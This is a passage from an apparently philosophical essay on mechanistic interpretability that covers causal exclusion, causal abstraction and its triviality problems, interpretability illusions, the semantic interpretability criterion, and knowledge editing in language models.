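James Woodward, whose view of causation Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt, rejects the third premise for cases like this. On his interventionist account, one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. The activations and their sum can both meet this condition. By the first premise, the sum cannot change while the activations stay the same, so asking whether it makes a difference when they are held fixed is like asking whether a team's average height matters while forbidding any change in the players' heights. Experimenters hold rival causes constant, but the activations are not rivals to the sum, because they make it up.

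Interventionists can also say when the higher-level variable is the better one to cite. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues repeat an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, the better cause to cite is that the target was red. Saying it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too.

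We can test this reply directly on the addition network. Suppose two neurons hold a and b separately, with activations of 4 and 5, and c is 3, so the output is 12. Activations of 2 and 7 would also have given 12, while 4 and 6 would have given 13. Citing the exact pair (4, 5) therefore wrongly suggests that any other pair would have changed the output. Citing the sum gives the right answer in every case. Setting the sum to 9 instead of 3 changes the output from 6 to 12, so the sum is a cause by Woodward's standard.

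This result depends on the mapping being right. If transplanting (4, 5) gave 12 but transplanting (2, 7) gave 14, "setting the sum to 9" would have no definite effect, because the outcome would depend on which pair made up the 9. The formula excludes this by requiring every low-level version of an intervention to have the effect that the algorithm gives. The reply to Kim is therefore only as good as the evidence from the swaps. In the middle layers of GPT-2, the partial sum fits only some inputs, so we can't say in general that a + b causes the answer.

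If each value of the sum, such as 9, were only ever made up of one pattern of activations, Kim's fourth premise would lose its support. The sum could then be identical to the pattern, so there would be nothing to exclude.

A defender of Kim could answer that a cause must produce its effect, and that Woodward has shown only that the output depends on the sum. But voltages in a chip make up the activations, and those voltages are sufficient for whatever the chip does next. If sufficiency at a lower level rules out causes at a higher one, it rules out the activations as well as the sum. Anyone who rejects the sum as a cause but still says that activations cause outputs needs a reason to treat the two differently, and the exclusion argument doesn't supply one.

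The interventionist reply gives a causal role to the variable S, but not to the fact that S is about numbers. As with the network that adds modulo 113, every swap would have the same result if the tokens stood for something else.

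## Checking that the mapping is not the interpreter's own work

Suppose a thermometer reads 12, 14, 17 and 15 degrees in four successive hours. If we label 12 and 17 "on" and 14 and 15 "off", the thermometer has gone through the states of a program that switches a light on and off twice. Putnam used this kind of labelling to argue that almost any object runs almost any program, as long as it passes through enough different states. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running a word processor because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure. If they are right, a claim that a system runs a certain algorithm is mostly about the person who chose the labels.

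The standard reply is that a program also determines what would have happened if things had gone differently. If the program switches the light off only when someone presses a button, the light would have stayed on without the press. Nothing about the thermometer corresponds to the button, and our labels don't cover the temperatures it might have shown instead. So a mapping has to match the sequence that did happen and also support counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened under other conditions.

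Causal abstraction requires interventions on the network and on the algorithm to have matching effects, so its definition seems to include this reply. In each interchange intervention, researchers give a variable a value it would not otherwise have had and check the result. But the definition does not limit how complicated the alignment map may be, and a sufficiently complicated map can produce the right results by itself.

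### A theorem about unlimited maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, and under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task. The theorem allows any reversible translation of a layer's activations into new coordinates, not only linear maps like the 20-degree rotation in the previous section, where each new coordinate was a weighted sum of the activations.

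It needs five assumptions.

- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, there are some activations that would make the network give that answer.
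- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer to every input when nobody intervenes.

Real networks may violate some of these assumptions. For example, a language model's last layer could be too narrow to make every word in its vocabulary the top answer, though this seems rare in practice.

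The two-neuron network that reports whether p and q are both 1 is small enough to illustrate the idea of the proof. An odd but correct algorithm for this task first computes E, whether p equals q, and then answers "true" if E holds and p is 1. The network does not compute E at these neurons, because each only adds multiples of p and q. We can still build a map under which every swap succeeds.

1. Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and translate the activations for each input into its number written twice. The activations for (1, 0) become the coordinates 3 and 3. This is possible because different inputs produce different activations.
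2. Treat the first coordinate as E, so that 1 and 4 mean "equal" and 2 and 3 mean "unequal". The second coordinate keeps track of the base input.
3. Swap the first coordinate, with (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source. The coordinates are now 1 and 3. In the algorithm, E is now true and p is still 1, so the network should answer "true", although the right answer for both inputs is "false".
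4. Decide what 1 and 3 translate back into. No input produces this pair, so we are free to choose. We choose activations of 1 and 1, which add up to 2. This is above the network's threshold of 1.8, so it answers "true".

There are 12 such mixed pairs. The algorithm predicts "true" for three of them and "false" for nine, and for each pair we can choose activations that produce the predicted output. The network then passes the test for every base and source. Sutter and colleagues do the same layer by layer for any countable set of inputs, and show that there are always enough unused activations.

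The success comes entirely from our list of 12 choices, and no rotation could have achieved it. When we swap one coordinate from (0, 0) into (1, 0), a rotation can give the two neurons a total of at most about 1.35, so the network would output "false" and the odd algorithm would fail.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. To test whether ordinary training finds such maps, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation in distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the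 other person's name.

A Pythia model with random weights can't do this task, yet the non-linear map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on untrained models of every size. The two smallest models fail the task even after full training, and the researchers could still align the algorithm with them, though less accurately. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network performs the task. The map was trained on a million swaps, each labelled with the right answer, so the map itself probably learned the task.

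Another experiment shows that non-linear maps can hide which algorithm a network uses. The task was to say whether a middle pair of objects matches and at least one of two outer pairs matches too. One algorithm combines the middle pair with each outer pair, then checks whether either combination holds. The other checks whether either outer pair matches before it considers the middle pair. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use the first algorithm at a particular layer. At that layer, linear maps gave the first algorithm a perfect score and the second about 75%. Non-linear maps gave both nearly perfect scores.

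Non-linear maps of a practical size can't do everything the theorem permits. In the hierarchical equality task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm whose only variable is the first object itself, and the non-linear map scored about 50%. When trained on only 1,000 examples, the map got over 99% of them right, but it could not fit the full set of more than a million. Arbitrary algorithms can therefore still fail in practice, but how often depends on the size of the map.

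Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps will miss whatever the network encodes non-linearly. If they allow any map, a perfect score is worthless as evidence, and they have no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes.

### Thousands of explanations for seven neurons

Even a strict limit on the map does not guarantee a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues matched variables directly to neurons, without translating the activations first. They used networks so small that they could check the candidate explanations one by one. A typical network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output neuron. It had learned "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one input is 1.

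They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute the function correctly on their own, and found 85. They then looked for consistent ways to read every neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of about 536 per circuit. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for exclusive or and searching for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 ways in total, and all 159 passed every swap. Altogether, more than 45,000 explanations of seven neurons passed the tests.

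A circuit from another network of the same size shows how there can be so many. One neuron in its second layer receives signals from two neurons in the first. We can read one signal as "not both inputs are 1" and the other as "neither input is 1".

| Network's inputs | "Not both" | "Neither" | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | on | on | middle |
| One 0 and one 1 | on | off | high |
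| 1 and 1 | off | off | low |

To read the neuron as a logic gate, we have to choose a threshold above which it counts as "on". If the threshold lies between low and middle, the neuron is on exactly when "not both" is on, so it could be copying that signal or computing "or" from "neither" and "not both". These readings differ only when "neither" is on and "not both" is off, which no input produces. If the threshold lies between middle and high, the neuron is on only when exactly one input is 1, so it already computes the circuit's answer and the output neuron can just pass it on. If the neuron is only copying "not both", another neuron in the same layer must compute the answer. Méloux and colleagues count 24 valid interpretations of this circuit.

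The median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, but not to one. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

These counts exaggerate the problem somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network may really store the same signal in two places. Exclusive or also has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so an explanation can easily pass its tests. A language model's much more varied inputs might rule out most of the candidate explanations. But nobody has shown that they do, and Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects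 the problem to disappear in large models has to explain why.

An explanation of a network can be called "the explanation" only when someone has tested the serious rivals and they have failed. Until then, it is one explanation that passes certain tests, though researchers routinely write about discovering "the circuit" for a task. An engineer who only wants to predict or control the network may not care which successful explanation she uses, but the choice matters to anyone asking what a state represents, because the explanations assign different roles to the same neuron. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle the choice, since it did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and an extra neuron is hardly evidence that an explanation is false.

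### A swap that works through the wrong parts

Linear maps can also mislead when there is no obvious rival. Distributed alignment search patches a subspace, replacing only the part of the activations that lies along certain directions. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as if a feature had changed, but by activating a normally dormant pathway. They call this an interpretability illusion.

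Three neurons are enough to reproduce the effect. Suppose a network receives a number x and has to output the same number.

| Neuron | Activation | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|
| First | x | None |
| Second | Always 0 | Twice its activation |
| Third | x | Its activation |

The third neuron alone produces the output. The first carries information about x that the network never uses, and the second is never active, but would affect the output if it were. If we take the direction that combines the first two neurons in equal parts and copy its value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 3, their activations change from 3 and 0 to 4 and 1. The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, the same as for an input of 5.

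Swapping either of the two neurons on its own leaves the output at 3, because the third neuron, which normally determines the output, still has its old value. This counts against the natural conclusion that this direction represents x.

Several developers of distributed alignment search responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They object that this definition can also count intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, including some that Makelov and colleagues themselves regard as sound. They attribute the illusions reported in real models to the way the patches were trained and evaluated. According to Méloux and colleagues, the reply also relies on the fact that researchers can still use these explanations to predict and control the model.

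Both sides can be right, because they are making different claims. Patching the direction in the three-neuron network does control the output, but the network does not normally use that direction to carry x to the output. A claim about what the network represents is a claim about how it normally works, so the illusion can make such claims wrong, even if it turns out to be less common than Makelov and colleagues feared. They ask only for more evidence that the network uses the patched directions, and do not reject subspace patching itself.

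The patch gives the second neuron an activation of 1, which no input ever does, and this is a warning sign. The map for the odd algorithm above also relied on activations that never occur normally. Such activations don't prove that the result is an illusion, since even a correct swap can combine values that never occur together, but they are a reason to examine the patched activations as well as the output.

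### What the remedies assume

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. This assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information along directions or in sets of directions. Results from the Pythia model with 410 million parameters give the hypothesis some support. Accuracy under a linear map rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, while the most complex map scored nearly 100% from the start. But Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found some information, such as information about sentence structure, encoded non-linearly. A linear map can pick out both coordinates of a circle together, so the circles in the network that adds modulo 113 are consistent with the hypothesis. Linear maps also don't prevent the three-neuron illusion.

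Researchers can report how complex a map has to be to reach a given accuracy, rather than ban non-linear maps. In the same Pythia model, maps with one or two layers became perfect only as the model's training went on, so the complexity required seems to reflect what the model has learned. This remedy assumes that whatever a network uses is easy to read out. It also needs a way to decide how much accuracy justifies an extra layer, and nobody has found one. Researchers never settled much the same argument about probes, which can also learn a task themselves if they are powerful enough.

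Testing the map on new kinds of input gave the clearest result. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but used familiar names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely new names, the non-linear map failed on the untrained model but still worked perfectly on the trained one. So this test can distinguish a model that has learned the task from one that has not, without ruling out non-linear encodings in advance. It assumes a genuine mechanism handles new inputs the same way as familiar ones. A model that used the algorithm only for common names would fail the test if the new names were rare.

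As a control, researchers can also fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If it scores about as well there, the score is no evidence of what the network has learned. The control assumes that the untrained network lacks the mechanism, which is safe for a task like working out who received a mango but less safe for simple properties of the input, since random weights can preserve those. A much lower score on the untrained network shows only that the map could not build the whole algorithm out of random activations. The same kind of map might still add a missing step when fitted to the trained network, whose activations carry more useful information.

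### Interpretations that the evidence cannot separate

If several interpretations pass every test, it may be better to treat them as a group than to choose one. Sun and Toneva count two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks implement both, and they can check whether two networks share an interpretation without identifying it. They make variants of each network by changing components that do not matter for the task. If both networks work in the same way, two variants of the first should be no more similar to each other than to a variant of the second. They measure similarity by how well a linear map can turn one variant's activations into another's. Their score, called congruity, is 0 if variants of the same network are always more similar to each other than to a variant of the other network, and 1 if this happens only half the time, as expected by chance.

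To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 transformers for each procedure. Four procedures sort the list, and two count to find duplicates. Transformers that used the same procedure had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with two names, it averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This fits earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

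The method uses a linear comparison, so it still depends on an assumption about how networks encode information. The researchers also need to know which components are irrelevant before they can make the variants. High congruity between two language models would show that an interpretation of one probably applies to the other, but not whether either has a variable for Texas.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose more generally that researchers specify the equivalence class of their hypothesis, the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish from it. Researchers can then claim only what all members of the set have in common. The paper compares this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

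In the exclusive-or circuit, one could test what the neuron computes by forcing "neither" on and "not both" off. The neuron should switch on if it is computing "or" of these two inputs, and stay off if it is copying "not both". But this combination never occurs when the network runs normally, so the result might not show much about what the neuron normally does. There may be no fact about the network's ordinary operation that makes one reading right rather than the other.

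### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues also use computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which divides questions into three kinds. Associational questions ask whether two things occur together. Interventional questions ask whether changing one changes the other. Counterfactual questions ask whether the outcome of a particular case would have been different if something had been changed. Evidence that answers one kind of question does not answer the later kinds.

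Their example is how language models refuse harmful requests. Suppose a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse. The layer may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both these activations and the refusal. Only an intervention can distinguish the two explanations. The table follows their analysis of refusal and of some common methods. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

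| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | One can read off refusal from this layer | The model represents refusal there |
| Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
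| A change to one jailbroken run makes the model refuse | The change would have caused a refusal in this run | The same change would work for other prompts |
| A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations well | Its features are one compact way to describe them | Its features are the model's own unique set of concepts |
| A feature's label predicts when it is active on new text | The label separates text that activates the feature from text that doesn't | The feature is about the thing named |
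| Removing a circuit changes the behaviour | This removal matters on the tested prompts | The behaviour depends on this circuit in particular |

High scores for labels also need a control. Heap and colleagues, cited by Joshi and colleagues, found that automatically generated labels could score highly even on random structure.

Joshi and colleagues consider most counterfactual claims about language models unverifiable without controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for claims about activations, since a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed. Claims about concepts are harder to verify. To find out what the model would have done if it had represented a request as harmful, we first have to know which activations to change, and that depends on the alignment map. So the standard reply to Putnam and Searle works well for activations, but for the variables of an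 algorithm it is only as reliable as that map.

Interchange intervention accuracy is also evidence from interventions. To claim that an internal state is the network's variable for "the state containing the city", researchers must also show that the map does not itself compute which state contains the city, that rival accounts fail, and that the network uses the internal state in normal operation.

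### Checks before accepting a mapping

- Fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. The check has failed if the score there is nearly as high.
- Test the map on inputs with new content, such as different names or cities, and not just new sentences. A drop to the score of an irrelevant location is a failure.
- Try simpler maps. If only a complex map works, it may be computing the variable itself.
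- Test rival algorithms and other locations with maps of the same complexity. If a rival does equally well, the evidence does not favour the proposed mapping.
- Swap the components of a patched direction separately, and compare the patched activations with ordinary ones. The patch is suspect if it works only by activating something that is normally inactive.
- Compare the wording of the conclusion with the experiments. It goes too far if it mentions "the mechanism" when nobody has tested a rival, or says that a state "represents" something when the only evidence is a probe.

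## Applying the semantic interpretability criterion

Even if a mapping passes every such check, the mapped states may not mean anything. The semantic interpretability criterion is meant to help settle whether they do, but it has no single agreed wording. Three versions date from 1990, when researchers were debating whether the small neural networks of the time could be models of the mind. Each version requires meaning in a different place, so a network can satisfy one and fail another.

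### Three versions from 1990

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad used the criterion to define a symbol system, such as formal logic. A symbol system consists of physical tokens, for example marks on paper, and explicit rules for combining them based only on their shapes. The last of his eight conditions, semantic interpretability, requires that one can systematically assign a meaning to the whole system and all its parts. He requires this of the whole system because one can interpret just about anything as following a rule, so a plausible interpretation of one part proves little. For example, we can describe a thermostat as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but the rule isn't written anywhere inside it. Harnad thought that neural networks allowed only such isolated interpretations, because their connections don't recombine according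 to a formal grammar.

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) applied the criterion to beliefs. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. Ramsey and colleagues say it treats beliefs as "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing other beliefs and behaviour. They call these assumptions propositional modularity.

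"Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose one belief at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. It also means that one belief can affect what a person thinks or does while another has no effect. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and folk psychology includes the assumption that there is a fact about which one did.

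The third version comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who used the term "tacit knowledge" for a kind of knowledge that a system could have without containing written-out rules. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) sets out Davies's three constraints.

- *Semantic description.* The system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- *Causal systematicity.* Inputs that share a pattern of meaning lead to their outputs through a common internal cause. All questions about where the Eiffel Tower is, for example, should go through the same mechanism.
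- *Syntactic structure.* Those inputs share some property that makes the system send them to that cause. "Syntactic" refers here to the physical form of the input, not to grammar.

| Version | What must have a meaning | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad | The whole system and every part | Explicit rules that combine tokens by shape |
| Ramsey and colleagues | Each belief | Each belief can be gained, lost and put to use separately |
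| Davies | Inputs and outputs | A common internal cause for inputs that share a pattern of meaning |

A record in a simple program can pass one version of the criterion and fail others. The program answers questions about landmarks from a table with a separate entry for every wording of every question. Each time it answers, a rule also joins two tokens into a record such as "EIFFEL PARIS" and adds it to a log that no part of the program reads. The record passes Harnad's test because both tokens have a meaning and they recombine in the same way in "LOUVRE PARIS". It fails the test for a belief because erasing it would not change any answer. It also fails Davies's test, because "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "Which city has the Eiffel Tower?" are answered from different entries, and the record causes neither answer.

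The versions don't form a simple ranking, though. A network with one discrete, meaningful and causally active state would satisfy Ramsey and colleagues' version even if the rest of it made no sense as a symbol system, but it would then fail Harnad's. Davies doesn't require the common cause itself to have a meaning, so his version allows causal structures that nobody can describe in semantic terms. Anyone who reports that a network's states are semantically interpretable therefore has to say which version they tested.

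### Sixteen propositions in shared weights

Ramsey and colleagues wanted to show that a network could store information without having beliefs, so they built Network A, which judges whether sentences such as "Dogs have fur" are true. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 propositions until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. If each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, the network has 68 weights, plus five constants for the hidden and output units. These 73 numbers store the answers for all 16 propositions.

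Ramsey and colleagues deny that any part of Network A is the belief that dogs have fur. Many weights and hidden units contribute to each answer, and each of them contributes to many answers, so they think it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about fur played a role when the network judged a sentence about fleas. But that kind of question is supposed to have an answer when it is about beliefs, as in Clouseau's case.

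Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same propositions and one more. The two networks differ in many places, and they found nothing in these differences that corresponds to the added proposition, whereas in a database one could point to the extra entry. One could train any number of further networks that also store the information that dogs have fur, and they would have nothing in common that one could state in terms of units and weights. In folk psychology, by contrast, people who believe that dogs have fur form a group about which one can make general predictions.

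They conclude that if human memory works like Network A, then beliefs, as folk psychology conceives of them, do not exist, just as phlogiston does not. The view that beliefs do not exist is called eliminativism. They take no view on whether human memory does work this way, and they restrict the argument to networks meant as theories of thinking itself. Someone who treats a network as a theory of the hardware that implements thinking can still find beliefs at a higher level.

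Ramsey and colleagues reject the reply that a network's beliefs are in its activations rather than its weights, because beliefs last. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even while thinking about something else, but a network has only one pattern of activation at a time. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", for example, its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, but only until it receives another input. The same argument applies to the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They are active only while the model processes a relevant prompt, so whatever they represent, they can't be the model's lasting belief that Dallas is in Texas.

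One could also identify the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce that pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accept that dispositions last, but argue that they are not separate enough to be beliefs. The same weights underlie all of them, so one can't say that the disposition concerning the hotel was active while the one concerning the train was not.

The philosopher Andy Clark disputed the claim that networks which store the same fact have nothing in common. He objected that it relied on looking for common features at the wrong level of description. Researchers can group a network's activation patterns by similarity, and the groups often have a clear meaning. Two networks with quite different weights may form similar groups. This is a good answer to the claim, but it doesn't show that a network can use one stored fact while another is idle.

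Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel addressed that second problem in 1994. They read Ramsey and colleagues as assuming that when the connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation those connections encode must be active too, and offered a network as a counterexample. Saidel had argued in his 1993 dissertation, *Folk Psychology, Learning, and Connectionism*, that supporters of network models and defenders of explanation by beliefs and desires were both right in some ways.

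The four-weight table used earlier to explain parameter decomposition shows why the assumption is false. Both of its pieces used all four weights, yet one could be inactive while the other was active. So two things stored in exactly the same weights can be causally separate.

This shows that shared weights can hold a discrete code, but not that Network A has one. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they can't rule out a hidden code and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They leave it to their critics to prove that one exists. The critics had few ways to do this in 1990, but researchers can now test for such a code with methods that split up weights.

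Even a successful split might not produce a list of beliefs. Network A learned that dogs have legs, and that both dogs and cats have fur, paws and fleas. Without further training, it correctly answered that cats have legs but not scales. This suggests that it stores something like a general resemblance between cats and dogs. A piece of the weights that stored this resemblance could be discrete, causally active and easy to interpret without being the belief that cats have legs.

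### Tacit knowledge and the meaning of "coffee"

Davies's version suits networks better because it doesn't require a separate part for each proposition. Budding argues that large language models can meet it. She places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A system has explicit knowledge if it looks the rule up in a store, as a database of capitals does. It merely conforms if its outputs match the rule.

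A system can easily conform to several different rules at once. A program that tells cats from dogs might conform both to the rule that cats have pointy ears and to the rule that cats have slit pupils. The philosopher W. V. Quine raised this difficulty for Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know the grammar of their language. If several sets of rules fit everything a speaker says, we still need to explain what makes one of them the set the speaker knows.

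Testing for causal systematicity can distinguish networks that behave identically. Suppose one network has a common cause for all its answers about the Eiffel Tower, another has memorised each answer separately, and both always answer "Paris". Changing the common cause changes all of the first network's answers about the tower, while changing a memorised link changes only one of the second's. Interventions also distinguished between the stored link from "Dallas" to "Austin" and the route through "Texas".

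Davies himself believed that networks with distributed representations could not have tacit knowledge, because they would fail the constraint of syntactic structure. The activation pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the one in "a cup of coffee". He reasoned that if no pattern is common to all inputs about coffee, nothing guarantees that the network will process them in the same way.

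Budding replies that the constraint doesn't require a shared pattern. In language models, words with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Her weaker version requires only that inputs with similar meanings be close together, because this leads to similar processing.

She could have made a stronger case when a word is repeated. In the transformers described earlier, a token starts with the same list of numbers in every sentence, apart from any information about its position, and context alters the list only in later layers. So uses of "coffee" do share a pattern at the start, and Davies's original demand is hard to meet mainly for paraphrases that use different words.

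For those paraphrases, closeness is an unreliable substitute. Image networks can give confident but absurd answers after changes to a picture that no human would notice, so a network may process close inputs differently. Closeness isn't always necessary either. In the network that adds modulo 113, the pairs 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 have no token in common, and their embeddings need not be close. They still lead to nearly the same values in the directions that carry the sum, and removing those directions ruins the network's answers. Both Davies and Budding look for the common element at the input, but a network can also create it during its computation, so it seems better to test for the common cause directly.

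### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Budding's evidence for a common cause comes from a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They used early language models, such as GPT-J, that complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They first used activation patching to find where the information about the tower mattered most. The results pointed to the feed-forward steps in the middle layers, at the last token of the tower's name.

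They then changed the weights there using their method, rank-one model editing, which treats a feed-forward step as a store of keys and values. The key is the pattern of activations that the name produces, and the value is what the step adds in response, such as information about the landmark's location. The method calculates a weight change that makes the same key produce a new value while altering the values of other keys as little as possible.

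For example, suppose a store has just two weights, initially 0 and 1. It multiplies each number in a key by the corresponding weight and adds the results to get a score. A positive score means Paris and a negative one means Rome. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, we subtract its key from the weights, which changes them to −1 and 0.

| Landmark | Key | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
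| Eiffel Tower | 1, 1 | 1 (Paris) | −1 (Rome) |
| Colosseum | 1, −1 | −1 (Rome) | −1 (Rome) |
| Louvre | 1, 0.5 | 0.5 (Paris) | −1 (Rome) |

Both weights have changed but the Colosseum's score has not, so the widespread differences between Network A and Network B don't by themselves show that the added proposition lacks a code of its own. Such an edit can still change other locations by accident. The Louvre's key is similar to the Eiffel Tower's, so the edited network also places the Louvre in Rome.

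Meng and colleagues tested for both effects. An edit generalises if the model also gives the new answer to paraphrases, and it is specific if answers about other things stay the same. According to Budding, both scores were high but not perfect. She concludes that the feed-forward step works as "a kind of causal common factor", which she takes as preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge.

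The edit was made with one sentence but changed the answers to others, which shows that many wordings depend on some of the same processing. It is weaker evidence that the original fact was stored in the edited weights. Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and found that edits in other places worked about as well, so the layer where tracing locates a fact does not predict where one can best edit it. The complaint by Vilas and colleagues mentioned at the start is based on this result.

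One likely reason is that each layer adds its output to the existing list of numbers. An edit at many layers can add enough of "Rome" to outweigh what the other layers contribute about Paris, which overrides the old fact without removing it. Another possible reason, according to Budding, is that the model holds the fact in several places. To show that a particular part is the common cause Davies had in mind, one would have to disable it and find that the model can no longer give the tower's location, however the prompt is worded, but keeps its other knowledge.

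Researchers later tested whether editing a fact changes a model's other answers as a change of belief should. If a model has taken in that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it should also say that the tower is in Italy. Roi Cohen and colleagues examined such ripple effects in 2023 and found that the editing methods of the time often failed to produce them. In tests with *MQuAKE*, a set of questions from the same year that require combining several facts, edited models could usually repeat the new fact but did badly at combining it with others. Later models and editing methods may do better.

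The failures matter more for Ramsey and colleagues' version of the criterion than for Davies's. Davies's version requires the model's responses to different wordings of one fact to have a common cause, and the edits provide some evidence that they do. Ramsey and colleagues require a belief to help produce other beliefs, so that someone who learns that the tower is in Rome comes to think that it is in Italy. An edit that changes all the paraphrases but none of the consequences supports the claim that the model has tacit knowledge of where the tower is, but not the claim that the edited state is a belief about it.

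There is also reason to doubt that common causes are the norm. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) argues that networks tend by default to rely on disconnected components that each work locally. Training usually finds such patchwork solutions first, and once they predict well enough, it has little pressure to replace them with a unified one. If so, researchers would have to establish causal systematicity separately for each kind of fact, and finding it for landmarks would be little evidence of it for, say, the side effects of medicines.

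### Meaning in the parts or only in the whole

The three versions assume that it is worth looking for meaning, or at least for common causes, inside the network. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) asks whether there is any reason to expect the inner parts to have meanings. He considers networks that scientists use to model things in the world, such as materials or the weather. There, representation is a relation between a model and its target, whereas in AI research a representation is usually an internal pattern that does some job for the network.

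In some models, each part corresponds to something in the target. If a formula predicts the price of a house as 50,000 plus 2,000 for each square metre, the number 2,000 has its own meaning, the price of one more square metre. At the other extreme, Duede describes a model of flowing liquids that uses discrete time steps and a two-dimensional grid. It reproduces the large-scale flow well, but the grid lines correspond to nothing in a real liquid.

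A small network can turn a model of one kind into the other. It could multiply the floor area by 4 and then by 500, or by 10 and then by 200, before adding 50,000. Both versions predict the same prices. Only the product, 2,000, corresponds to anything in the housing market, so the number 4 has no meaning by itself.

In the 2025 revision of his paper, Duede concludes that we generally have no good reason to think that deep networks are "locally semantically decomposable", meaning that they consist of stable parts that each represent some aspect of the target. In his view, their capacity to represent belongs largely to the whole network. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) draws much the same distinction and proposes that scientists treat a machine-learning model as representing a phenomenon "only as a whole".

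Duede's case rests partly on how easily people read meanings into a network. One team trained a network to predict the energy involved in forming a chemical compound. They saw elements grouped by their position in the periodic table in its first layer, and signs of interactions between elements in later layers. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede objects that they assumed, rather than showed, that the layers represent chemistry. Heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affect the output, have a similar weakness. A map for a photograph of an eagle might seem to show that the network relies on the beak, when it is using the blurred background typical of wildlife photographs.

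His other main argument is that if representations are distributed, any meaning assigned to a single unit would be an accident of the training run. When every unit helps to represent everything, adding one training example, or just repeating the training, changes what every unit contributes. He compares this to the Fourier transform, in which changing a pattern at one point changes all the waves that make it up.

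The comparison can also be used against him, because this transform revealed the handful of frequencies in the network that adds modulo 113. A computation can be spread over all the parts under one description and concentrated in a few under another. So failing to find meaningful neurons or weights doesn't show that a network has no meaningful parts.

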